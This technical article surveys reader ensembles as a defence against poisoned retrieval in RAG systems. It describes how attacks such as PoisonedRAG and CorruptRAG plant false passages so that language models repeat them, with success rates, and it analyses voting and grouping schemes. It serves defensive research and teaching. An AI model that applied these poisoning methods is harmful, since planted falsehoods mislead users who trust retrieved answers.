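# Reader ensembles against poisoned retrieval: combining several reading models to resist injected false evidence

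## Readers, poisoned passages and the idea of voting

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's internal files or the open web. This lets the model use documents that were not in its training data, but it also gives some control over the answer to anyone who can write to the collection. A reader ensemble defends against people who use that control to plant falsehoods. Several runs of a language model each answer the question, and a rule, most simply a vote, combines their answers into one, so a false passage that misleads one run does not determine the result by itself.

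### The retriever and the reader

The system uses two components, a retriever and a reader, to answer a question from the collection. The retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts cover similar topics, and returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the USENIX Security paper that introduced the basic attack, set k to five. A reader is one run of a language model that takes the question and some passages and returns an answer, so two readers may be the same model given different passages.

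The retriever's score does not measure truth. A passage with the wrong release date for a telephone is as close to a question about that date as a passage with the right one, and may well be closer if somebody wrote it to match the question.

The reader does not reliably make up for this. The prompt in the PoisonedRAG experiments, given in the appendix of the longer version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), tells the model to answer briefly from the passages and to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there. A model that follows this prompt exactly will repeat a false passage. It's hard to call that a malfunction, since people build RAG systems because a model's memory is incomplete and goes out of date, and a model that ignored its passages whenever they contradicted its memory would be of little use for recent events. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan,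 Chen and colleagues, 2023), which proposed "reader ensemble" as a defence, also points to training, in which reading models learn from clean data to extract an answer from any plausible source.

A reader sometimes answers from memory despite a planted passage. In one failed attack from the PoisonedRAG appendix, the planted passage claimed that chemists had renamed the acetate ion the sulfate ion. It also mentioned the old name, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate".

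### The PoisonedRAG attack

A poisoned passage is one that an attacker plants to make the system give a chosen false answer. In the attack of Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, then adds a handful of passages to the collection. The retriever must return each passage for that question, and each passage must lead a model to the false answer when it is the only passage the model has.

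The attacker needs little knowledge of the system. Zou and colleagues assume someone who cannot see the collection, inspect the language model or send it queries. The attacker also knows nothing about the retriever in their black-box setting, but has its parameters in their white-box setting, which is realistic wherever a system uses a published retriever. The attacker does control some text in the collection, by editing Wikipedia, putting up web pages, or working inside the company whose files the system searches. The attack needs about five passages per question, and the paper cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

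The main experiment used three standard question sets, each with its own collection: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five poisoned passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 then answered from the five passages that the retriever returned. Its clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when no passage is poisoned, was 70%, 80% and 83% on the three sets. The attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer, was 97%, 99% and 91% in the black-box setting. The rates were similar when the attacker knew the retriever (97%, 94% and 90%). Seven other models were about as vulnerable, with black-box rates on Natural Questions ranging from 88% for Vicuna-7B to 97% for GPT-4. These numbers come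 from automatic text matching. Checking by hand lowered some of them slightly, including GPT-4's, which fell to 92%.

These rates were measured with five passages planted and five retrieved, so nearly everything the reader received was false. The poison fraction, the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, was about 0.96 on Natural Questions. Combining readers could not have helped much, because there was hardly any true evidence for them to use. An ensemble could help only when the system retrieves more passages than the attacker has planted. Zou and colleagues tested that condition with a single reader. The attack succeeded less often as the number of retrieved passages grew past five, but with fifty passages, about a tenth of them poisoned, the black-box attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

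Later studies measured lower success rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the black-box attack and found success rates of 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on each of the other two sets. When they added more passages containing the true answers to the collections, the rate on Natural Questions dropped to 11% with a moderate addition and 3% with a large one, mostly because true passages crowded the planted ones out of the retrieved set. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, reused the original poisoned passages against a different retriever and models from the Claude, Mistral and Llama families, and measured 79% on Natural Questions without any defence. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, but newer models are still vulnerable.

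A poisoned passage, in the sense used here, is a false statement in the form of an ordinary document. It contains no command, so a reader that ignored every instruction in its passages would still repeat it. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a passage hides a command telling the model what to output. The two attacks call for different filters, since a command looks out of place in an encyclopedia article and a wrong number doesn't. Which attack works better is unsettled. Zou and colleagues found false evidence stronger on all three question sets, while Zhang and colleagues found instructions stronger on the same three (94% against 62% on Natural Questions).

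### One reader, ten passages

A user might type "how much square feet is a basketball court" into a search box. *A Model-Based Approach to Shot Charts Estimation in Basketball* (2024) notes that an NBA court measures 94 by 50 feet, so the true answer is 4,700 square feet. An attacker wants the system to answer 5,000. The retriever returns ten passages, two of them poisoned, so the poison fraction is 0.2.

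A single reader given eight honest passages and two poisoned ones can still be misled. The honest passages are about basketball courts, but they weren't written to answer this question. One may describe the floorboards and another the height of the hoop. Several may give the length and width but not the area. One may describe the international court, which at 28 by 15 metres comes to about 4,520 square feet, a third figure that is correct for that court. The two poisoned passages both state 5,000 square feet explicitly. For a model whose task is to find the answer in the text, they are the best match, and they agree with each other.

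The closest measurements are in the *PoisonedRAG* appendix, where the researchers fixed the number of poisoned passages among five. The black-box attack then succeeded at these rates:

| Poisoned passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

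One planted passage among five was enough to mislead the reader about half the time. The basketball example has the same poison fraction, but two in ten may not behave exactly like one in five, since the two false passages corroborate each other and there are more clean passages to counter them. Still, the table rules out the idea that a reader weighs its passages evenly, because one false passage in five would then almost never prevail.

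Clean passages help when they contain the answer. GPT-4 was asked who wrote "What Child Is This?" and given a planted passage that named John Newton and a clean one that named William Chatterton Dix. It answered Dix.

### Three ways to arrange several readers

In a reader ensemble, several readers answer the same question and a rule combines their answers into one. The designer can vary the model, the passages, or both across readers.

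In a **shared-evidence ensemble**, different models all read the same passages. In the example, three models from three companies would each read all ten. This protects against mistakes peculiar to one model, such as a slip in multiplying 94 by 50 or a misread sentence. It is weak against poison because both planted passages reach every reader. Zou and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how weak. On Natural Questions, the three models that their black-box attack misled least often were Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-33B and GPT-3.5, which avoided the attacker's answer on 12, 9 and 8 of the hundred questions, 29 times in all. A vote among them denies the attacker a majority only if at least two avoid that answer on the same question, which could have happened on at most 14 questions. Almost all the retrieved passages in that test were poisoned, so splitting them among the readers would not have rescued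 the answers either. Mohanty and colleagues built a shared-evidence panel with models from three vendors and report agreement as high as 0.96 while the attack success rate approached 99%, so agreement was no sign of a correct answer.

**One model, separate groups of passages.** In a divided-evidence ensemble, each reader sees only its own group of passages. A poisoned passage, however persuasive, can mislead only the reader that receives it, so the number of readers misled this way cannot exceed the number of poisoned passages. After their own panel failed, Mohanty and colleagues concluded that independence comes from isolating the passages, not from mixing vendors. RobustRAG, an earlier defence that reads each passage in isolation, has a provable bound based on this principle. The drawback is that a reader alone with a poisoned passage lacks the honest passage that might have corrected it,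 which is the situation the attacker wrote for. Had GPT-4 received only the passage about John Newton, it would very likely have answered Newton. The design therefore depends on the other readers outvoting those that receive poison. Because all the readers are the same model, they also share its weaknesses.

A divided-evidence ensemble can also use **different models to read separate groups of passages**. In principle, this limits how much a planted passage or one model's flaws can affect the result. But the result then depends on which model gets which group. A weak model may misread an honest passage that a stronger one would have read correctly, so the correct answer loses a vote.

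None of the three helps once poison reaches most of the readers.

### Counting the votes

Suppose that n readers return the answers $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$. Simple majority voting gives the answer

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 if reader i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and the formula picks the answer with the most. Before counting, the system has to recognise "4,700", "4700 sq ft" and "forty-seven hundred square feet" as one answer.

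Despite its name, the rule requires only a plurality, so the winner needs more votes than any rival but may have fewer than half. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), an evaluation of language models on legal documents, requires a strict majority. It accepts an answer only if more than half of all responses, including invalid ones, contain it, and otherwise returns no decision.

Suppose each of ten readers receives one of the ten basketball passages. In the best case, every honest passage contains what its reader needs, and the vote is eight for 4,700 and two for 5,000. The attacker loses under either rule, even though both planted passages misled their readers. With k fixed at ten, each additional planted passage replaces an honest one, so the margin shrinks by two votes each time, to 7 to 3, then 6 to 4, then a tie.

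In practice, some honest passages won't lead their readers to the right answer. Suppose three of the eight honest passages contain no dimensions, so their readers reply that they don't know, and one describes the international court. That leaves four votes for 4,700, two for 5,000, one for 4,520 and three readers without an answer. Plurality voting still returns 4,700. A strict majority of ten requires six votes, so under that rule the system returns nothing, which the user may or may not prefer to an answer with four votes. If only one of the eight honest passages contains the court's size and the other seven readers find no answer, the attacker wins by two votes to one under plurality voting, even though the poison fraction is still 0.2. An honest passage counts against the attacker only if a reader can get the right answer from that passage alone.

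## Dividing the retrieved passages among readers

The designer of a divided-evidence ensemble must decide how large to make each group of passages and which passages to group together. Both decisions depend on p, the number of the k retrieved passages that an attacker could have poisoned. A planted passage that the retriever never returns does no harm, so p excludes it. One planted document can count twice if the system cuts documents into short passages.

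### How many poisoned passages to expect

The PoisonedRAG attacker planted five passages per question, but one can be enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that outnumbering the honest passages takes a lot of resources and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one passage per question. The attacker knows the correct answer but, as in PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, cannot see inside the system. The planted passage is designed to make a reader discount the honest passages retrieved with it. Mohanty and colleagues, who compiled published results, list attack success rates of 86% to 98% for CorruptRAG's two versions on the three PoisonedRAG question sets.

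Those rates are for systems that pool the passages. If each reader gets one passage, the CorruptRAG passage can't discredit the others and affects only one vote. But there may be few correct votes to outweigh it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 50 Natural Questions items with no planted passages and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the top five passages supported the answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. Five readers with one passage each would then usually cast at most two correct votes, and an attacker with two planted passages could tie or win.

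Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, instead spread one false claim over five passages. Most only hint at the claim, and none looks much like an attack when read alone. They tested the attack in 108 set-ups, varying the question set, retriever, model, number of retrieved passages and number of databases, and used regression to separate the effects. Retrieving five passages instead of two made the retriever about 14 percentage points more likely to return at least one poisoned passage, and raised the attack success rate by about 8 points.

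They tested single readers with pooled passages, not ensembles. Dividing the passages should weaken this attack, because the hints only add up if one reader sees them together. But even a hint that misleads no reader displaces a clean passage from the top k, so it's safer to count all five hints.

The search index can make the poison fraction worse without any help from the attacker. Comparing a question with millions of vectors one by one is slow, so large systems often use an approximate index, which sorts the vectors into cells and searches only the cells nearest the question. It sometimes misses an honest passage that a full search would have found. It is less likely to miss a planted one, because the attacker wrote it to lie close to the question. If r is the recall, the share of the true top k that the index returns, Mohanty and colleagues estimate the poison fraction as

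$$\rho = \frac{p}{p + r(k - p)}.$$

With perfect recall this is just p/k, and it rises as recall falls. They measured recall on the Natural Questions collection, sorted into 6,550 cells, with k set to five:

| Cells searched | Recall | Poison fraction with one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.216 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.207 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.203 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.203 |

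(The paper prints 0.263 in the first row, but its formula gives 0.258.) Small shifts in the poison fraction can matter. On this question set, a filter that favored passages sharing vocabulary with the rest began to rank poisoned passages above honest ones at a poison fraction of 0.214. The fraction is higher than that when the index searches four cells or fewer.

The formula treats a missed passage as an empty place. An index would normally fill that place with the next-best passage, so the fraction by simple count would stay at 0.2. But the system still loses an unpoisoned passage good enough to answer from. For an ensemble, this is nearly as bad as an empty place, since the reader that gets the replacement will probably find no answer. At sixteen cells the loss is small, so the remedy is to measure recall and not tune the index for speed alone.

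### The first divide-and-vote experiment

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Pan and colleagues proposed dividing the passages among readers, a method they called "divide-and-vote". They used 1,500 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one fake document supporting a chosen false answer. Depending on the version of the experiment, the document was a new article, a real passage with a few details changed, or a list that restated the false answer in ten ways. The fakes were cut into 100-word passages, which came to between one and two per question and at most 0.02% of the collection.

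The defence divided the retrieved passages into groups by relevance to the question. Each reader answered from one group, and the system returned the most common answer. The researchers tried several configurations and reported the best, which had five readers with ten passages each. They scored it by exact match, the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matches a reference answer word for word. A single reader scored 37.13 on the clean collection. The last column below shows how much of the drop from that score voting recovered, as a share of the drop.

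| Fake document | One reader | Five readers, voting | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New article | 30.07 | 33.33 | 46% |
| Altered real passage | 27.33 | 30.67 | 34% |
| Restated false answer | 23.67 | 29.00 | 40% |

The original table's caption lists the single reader as Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a smaller model trained to answer from many passages at once, with 50 passages. This appears to be a mistake, because all three baseline scores match, to two decimal places, the scores that Pan and colleagues report elsewhere for GPT-3.5 with ten passages. FiD's scores, with 100 passages, were much higher.

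The ensemble read 50 passages and the single reader it beat read ten, so some of the gain may have come from the additional evidence rather than from keeping the poison apart. A voting score on the clean collection would help to separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't give one. With 50 passages, the ensemble almost certainly received poison on more questions than the single reader did, which counts in its favour. The top ten passages included a fake for 50%, 67% and 49% of the questions (in the order of the table), and the top 100 included one for 82%, 92% and 77%.

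The gains are also not large compared with the likely sampling error. Pan and colleagues tested another defence, a prompt warning the reader that some passages may mislead it, on a random 300 of the 1,500 questions. The voting scores are all multiples of 1/300, so they probably come from the same sample. With 300 questions, a score near 30 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and voting raised scores by 3.3, 3.3 and 5.3 points. Still, voting helped against every kind of poisoning, whereas the warning prompt helped against the new articles (32.53), hurt against the altered passages (25.47) and made no difference against the third kind.

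A single FiD reader with 100 passages scored 42.27, 42.80 and 30.53 under the same attacks, beating the ensemble each time. FiD had an advantage because it was trained on Natural Questions. Even so, switching to a better reader helped more in this experiment than adding four more readers of the same kind.

### Giving one reader more passages

An alternative that takes less computation is to retrieve more passages and give them all to one reader, so that genuine passages dilute the poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues also tested this, varying the number of passages up to a limit of ten for GPT-3.5, whose input could hold no more. They measured the share of its unpoisoned score that each system lost to poisoning, averaged over two retrievers and two question sets, the second about Covid-19 news. More passages made little difference and sometimes increased the loss.

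Their explanation is that readers rely on a few highly relevant passages no matter how many they receive, and a planted passage is usually one of those few. Deeper retrieval also brings in poisoned passages that shallower retrieval would have missed, as the top-ten and top-100 figures show. The regression by Pereira and colleagues is consistent with this.

Retrieving more passages helps once all the poisoned ones are in the set, but it can hurt before that. Zou and colleagues' attack weakened as retrieval went past five passages. Poisoned passages already filled the top five, so nearly every further passage was clean. The 2023 attacker planted one document, which often ranked below tenth place, so deeper retrieval could bring it in.

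An ensemble can make better use of the additional passages, because each unpoisoned group adds a vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence with a provable bound. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 2 to 20 improved both its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy (the share of questions for which a correct answer provably survives any attack within a stated limit). The gains shrank beyond ten passages, because lower-ranked passages usually add little relevant information.

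### How large to make the groups

If each group has g passages, there are m = ⌈k/g⌉ groups, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since the poison reaches at most p of the readers, the correct answer wins whenever m > 2p, provided that every other reader answers correctly. For the basketball question, with ten passages and two of them poisoned, the options are these:

| Passages per reader | Readers | Most readers the poison can reach | Readers certain to be free of it |
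|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only groups of one or two leave the attacker in a minority. Against a single poisoned passage, groups of up to four would do.

The argument for giving each reader more passages is that a reader with no poisoned passages may still lack the answer. In the less favourable version of the example, only four of the eight honest passages led readers to answer 4,700 square feet, so giving each reader one passage produced a four-to-two vote for that answer.

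Now pair the ten passages at random. A pair of honest passages includes at least one of the four useful ones with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{4}{2}}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{22}{28} \approx 0.79,$$

against 0.5 for a single honest passage. Each clean reader is more likely to answer, but there are fewer clean readers. Eight times out of nine the two poisoned passages fall into different pairs, which leaves three clean pairs and, on average, about 2.4 correct votes against two false ones. The margin has shrunk from two votes to less than half a vote. This is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that a poisoned passage always prevails over the honest one beside it.

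Readers given pairs of passages do better when no passage is sufficient alone. If one passage gives only the court's length and another only its width, ten readers who each see one passage produce no correct answer, so two false votes decide the result. A reader with both passages can multiply 94 by 50 to get the area.

Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, using Mistral-7B as the reader and ten Google Search passages per question. With one passage per reader, one of their two methods for combining the outputs reached 62% clean accuracy, compared with 69% for a single reader given all ten passages. Groups of three passages removed this loss, but certified accuracy declined as the groups grew. Their other method reached 71% with one passage per reader, so small groups need not reduce clean accuracy when many of the pages state the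 answer.

Not every collection repeats the answer so often. In the 2023 study, the top 100 Wikipedia passages mentioned the answer 17 times on average, and the first passage containing it ranked about eighth. The news collection averaged 12 mentions, and the first such passage ranked about eighteenth. With one passage per reader, most readers of the news collection would find no answer. A designer can check this beforehand by running the readers on clean questions with different numbers of passages each and counting how many find the answer.

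### Questions that need more than one passage

A multi-hop question needs facts from several passages, such as the name of a film's director from one and the director's birthplace from another. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) shows that isolated reading works badly for such questions.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* reports that only 58% of the paragraphs HotpotQA marks as necessary contain the answer, and that 502 of the 700 questions examined have exactly one marked paragraph containing it. If each reader received one passage, the correct answer to most of these questions would likely get about one vote, and two poisoned passages would outvote it.

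Even that one vote is doubtful. In the same study, an entailment model, which classifies whether a text supports a statement, could not reliably identify the paragraph containing the correct answer, even when given that answer. The statement depended on both paragraphs, so neither supported it alone. A reader that receives a list of birthplaces but not the name of the film's director has the same problem.

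Giving each reader a larger group of passages helps only to a limited extent. If a question needs two particular passages out of ten, random pairing puts them together one time in nine, and random groups of five do so four times in nine. Even then, only one reader receives both passages.

Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop questions, but they suggest splitting a complex question into simple ones and running the defence on each. *SupportChain* (2026) shows one way to do this, although it is meant to improve small readers, not to defend against poisoning. A model rewrites the question as a sequence of sub-questions, usually two to four, each answerable from one Wikipedia paragraph. Later sub-questions can refer to earlier answers. For a comparison, such as which of two people is older, the model writes a separate sub-question for each birth date and leaves the comparison to the end.

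An ensemble could then vote on every sub-question, but the errors accumulate. If each vote is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of three votes is right about 73% of the time. The attacker also needs to win only one vote, and a false answer early in the chain makes the later searches look for the wrong person or place.

### Which passages to put together

Grouping by rank is the simplest method. Xiang and colleagues group neighbouring passages, so if each group has two, the first reader gets the passages ranked first and second. Poisoned passages written for the same question often rank close together, and putting two of them in the same group corrupts one vote instead of two. The drawback is that the last reader gets the least relevant passages, yet its vote counts as much as the first reader's.

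Grouping passages by neighbouring rank also lets a planted passage affect readers that never see it. With two passages per reader, a planted passage at rank one pushes every honest passage down a place, so the old first passage now shares a reader with the planted one, and the old second and third are paired. Two passages that answered the question together may then go to different readers. With one passage per reader, there are no pairs to split, and the only honest passages lost are those pushed out of the top k.

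Researchers disagree about whether a high rank is also a reason to trust a passage. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that it is in web search, where search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades and the top places are harder to poison than the lower ones. Their system reads each passage separately and can favour higher-ranked passages when the answers conflict. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate rank. That assumption is safer for a retriever that ranks by similarity alone, because a PoisonedRAG passage reaches the top by resembling the question.

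Random grouping gives every reader a similar mix of strong and weak passages, and it stops an attacker who can influence the ranking from choosing which passages share a reader. But it usually sends poisoned passages to different readers. In the ten-passage example with pairs, two poisoned passages reach two readers eight times in nine, so a designer who groups at random should still plan for the worst case.

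Grouping by source gives one reader all the retrieved passages from the same website, account or database. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that does this, producing one answer per source and then taking a vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability. An attacker who puts five false pages on one website gets only one vote. The method is less useful for a collection like Wikipedia, where a single source has many writers, unless the system can tell the contributors apart. It also takes more computation when there are many sources, because each needs its own reader.

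Adding sources helps only if the attacker can't write to them. The database experiments by Pereira and colleagues illustrate this, although their readers saw pooled passages rather than passages grouped by source. Adding a second copy of the collection lowered the attack success rate by about 8 percentage points, and poisoning the second copy as well raised it by 11. If the attacker can't write to the added sources, grouping by source is the strongest of these methods, because the attacker's votes depend on how many sources they control rather than on how many pages they can write.

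## Choosing the reader models

However the designer divides the passages, using several different models to read them could help for two reasons. Some models repeat planted claims less often than others. If the models that do repeat them do so on different questions, a vote can also recover answers that each model would sometimes get wrong alone. Researchers have measured how often individual models repeat planted claims, but the large studies of shared mistakes did not include an attacker.

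### How far models differ under attack

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested five models on 15 scenarios in which planted documents carried harmful guidance, such as advice to switch off login checks. Each model received five harmless documents and two planted ones. An automatic text comparison counted the attack as a success if the planted guidance appeared in the output. GPT-4o-mini separately judged whether the output was unsafe.

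| Model | Planted guidance in the output | Output judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 4 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank five models, even though the results range widely. GPT-5.3 and GPT-4o are one scenario apart, and a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3 runs from about 25% to 70%. Only Llama 4 stands out, and even its gap from Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from only five scenarios. GPT-5.3 also ran at a higher temperature (the setting that controls how random each word choice is) than the others, because its interface required it.

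Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks fourth on one of the two measures and first on the other. Thornton attributes the difference to the model acknowledging the planted material without passing on usable instructions. That is a strength, but it may not carry over to false facts. Training a model to withhold dangerous instructions gives it a reason to hold back when a document tells people to disable a login check, but no reason to doubt a wrong release date.

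Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, come closer to the case that matters here. Their main subject is tracing a bad answer back to the words that caused it, but they began by testing six models under five poisoning attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They sorted each response into one of three classes: the model abstained, it repeated a planted falsehood, or it gave some other answer. These are the results for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, with the last column added for comparison:

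| Model | Abstained (Natural Questions) | Other answer (Natural Questions) | Repeated the poison (Natural Questions) | Repeated the poison (MS-MARCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 5% | 95% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 8% | 92% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 8% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 6% | 80% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6% | 3.8% | 47.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

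This spread is much larger than Thornton's, and it is consistent across attacks. In all ten combinations of attack and question set, GPT-5-mini repeated the injected false information at most 10.4% of the time, while Gemma 7B repeated it at least half the time. Replacing Gemma with GPT-4o-mini would roughly halve the attack success rate even without an ensemble.

The low rate for GPT-5-mini needs careful interpretation, though, because the model abstained on 88% to 97% of the questions and almost never gave the correct answer. Correct answers have no class of their own and would have to fall under "other answer", so GPT-5-mini can have answered at most 0.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly under this attack.

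The value of an abstention depends on whether the readers share their evidence. In a shared-evidence ensemble, if two readers abstain and a third repeats the poison, the attacker wins a plurality vote by one to none. In a divided-evidence ensemble, abstaining is nearly as good as answering correctly, because the other readers have clean passages and will answer. If both poisoned readers in the basketball example abstained, the best-case vote would change from 8–2 to 8–0. This assumes that the cautious model does answer when its passages are clean. A designer therefore also needs its abstention rate on clean passages, since a model that abstains on everything would look just as safe in this table.

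The ranking of the models can also change with the attack, so a ranking based on one attack can't be relied on for another. Under AbvDecoding, an attack that produces fluent, natural-looking passages, Qwen 2.5 repeated the injected false information on 40% of the Natural Questions items and GPT-4o-mini on 57%. Qwen 2.5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini under each of the other four attacks.

Older reading models differed much less. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) tested five models that extract an answer from the text: RoBERTa, SpanBERT, Longformer, ELECTRA and, in a later revision of the paper, DeBERTa-V3. It added about 10,000 fake passages to a collection of a million Wikipedia paragraphs. Each fake was a real passage in which a language model had replaced the answer to a test question with something else. Exact-match scores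 ranged from 53.7 to 62.3 on the clean collection and from 25.3 to 29.5 with the fakes added. Every model lost between 52% and 54% of its score.

That uniformity probably comes more from the retriever than from the readers. All five models received the same five passages per question, and the fakes had pushed out many true ones, cutting the share of questions with the true passage among the five from 76% to 46%. In a smaller test on 500 questions, the researchers gave each model the true passage with three altered copies of it, and measured the loss against its score on the true passage with three unrelated ones. The losses were smaller than in the first test and varied more between models, from 14% of the score for DeBERTa-V3 to 22% for SpanBERT. Human readers lost 20% in the same test. Differences between models only become useful once the true evidence reaches them, so better readers can't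 substitute for retrieving enough genuine passages.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Average failure rates don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. If two models each give the attacker's answer on 30% of questions, they may do so on the same questions or on entirely different ones. Only in the second case does one model avoid the attacker's answer whenever the other gives it.

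Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of overlap using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They left out questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree on most questions whether or not they make the same errors.

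Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agree most. On Helm, accuracy had the largest effect. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared failures, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, where the models are open and their ancestry is known, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, while the same rise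 in both models' accuracy added 5. In a smaller test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

The models one would most like to use in an ensemble are the ones whose errors overlap most. Choosing models from different vendors does not reliably prevent this overlap. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

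Such overlap can weaken a vote, as a benchmark from October 2026 suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A vote among all 15 scored 0.843, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

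Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which seems too sweeping given these numbers. The fifteen models' scores average about 0.75, so the vote beat the average by nearly ten points, and it beat eleven of the models individually. It lost to the four strongest, whose votes were outnumbered eleven to four by those of weaker models. Shared errors partly explain the loss, but so does giving the weakest models an equal vote. A vote among only the four strongest would better separate the two explanations.

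They also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that strong models cluster together regardless of vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure counts shared correct answers, so strong models would look similar even if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

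The models made all of these errors while answering from memory, with no retrieved passages and nobody trying to mislead them. Poisoning makes matters worse in one respect. Two models that get an ordinary question wrong may choose different wrong answers and so split the wrong vote, but two models that repeat a poisoned passage both give the answer the attacker chose. How often two models fail on the same attacked question is unknown, and the leaderboards don't measure it.

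### Sampling one model several times

The simplest way to get several answers is to run one model repeatedly on the same passages, with randomness in its word choice providing some variety. The vote then returns the answer the model tends to give most often, which removes occasional errors. But if the model gives the attacker's answer in most of its runs on a question, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed than a single run would.

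Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured how similar models' errors are, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. Raising the temperature made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the ensemble's error by only about 1%, because the answers still centered on the same wrong value. The task involved no retrieval or poisoned evidence, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for a question-answering system built on a larger model.

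Poison seems to reduce the variety further. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer multi-hop questions ten times each, with either five honest documents or three honest and two poisoned ones. The ten answers were more alike when the documents included poison, and the model assigned higher probabilities to the words it produced. Ren and colleagues trace this to attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The model spread its attention fairly evenly when all the documents were honest, but concentrated it on the planted text when some were poisoned.

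The finding comes from one small model, but it fits how attackers write, since a planted passage states one answer outright. A designer who treats agreement among samples as a sign of reliability would then trust the poisoned answers most.

*Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) describes VOTE-RAG, a vote of this type. Several copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each write a search query for the question, and the system pools everything the queries retrieve. The copies then read the same pool and vote. Xie and Sun designed VOTE-RAG to reduce hallucination, where a model states something false that nobody planted, and they report no test with poisoned passages.

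With three copies, VOTE-RAG changed the exact-match score of an ordinary RAG system as follows, on 500 questions from each set:

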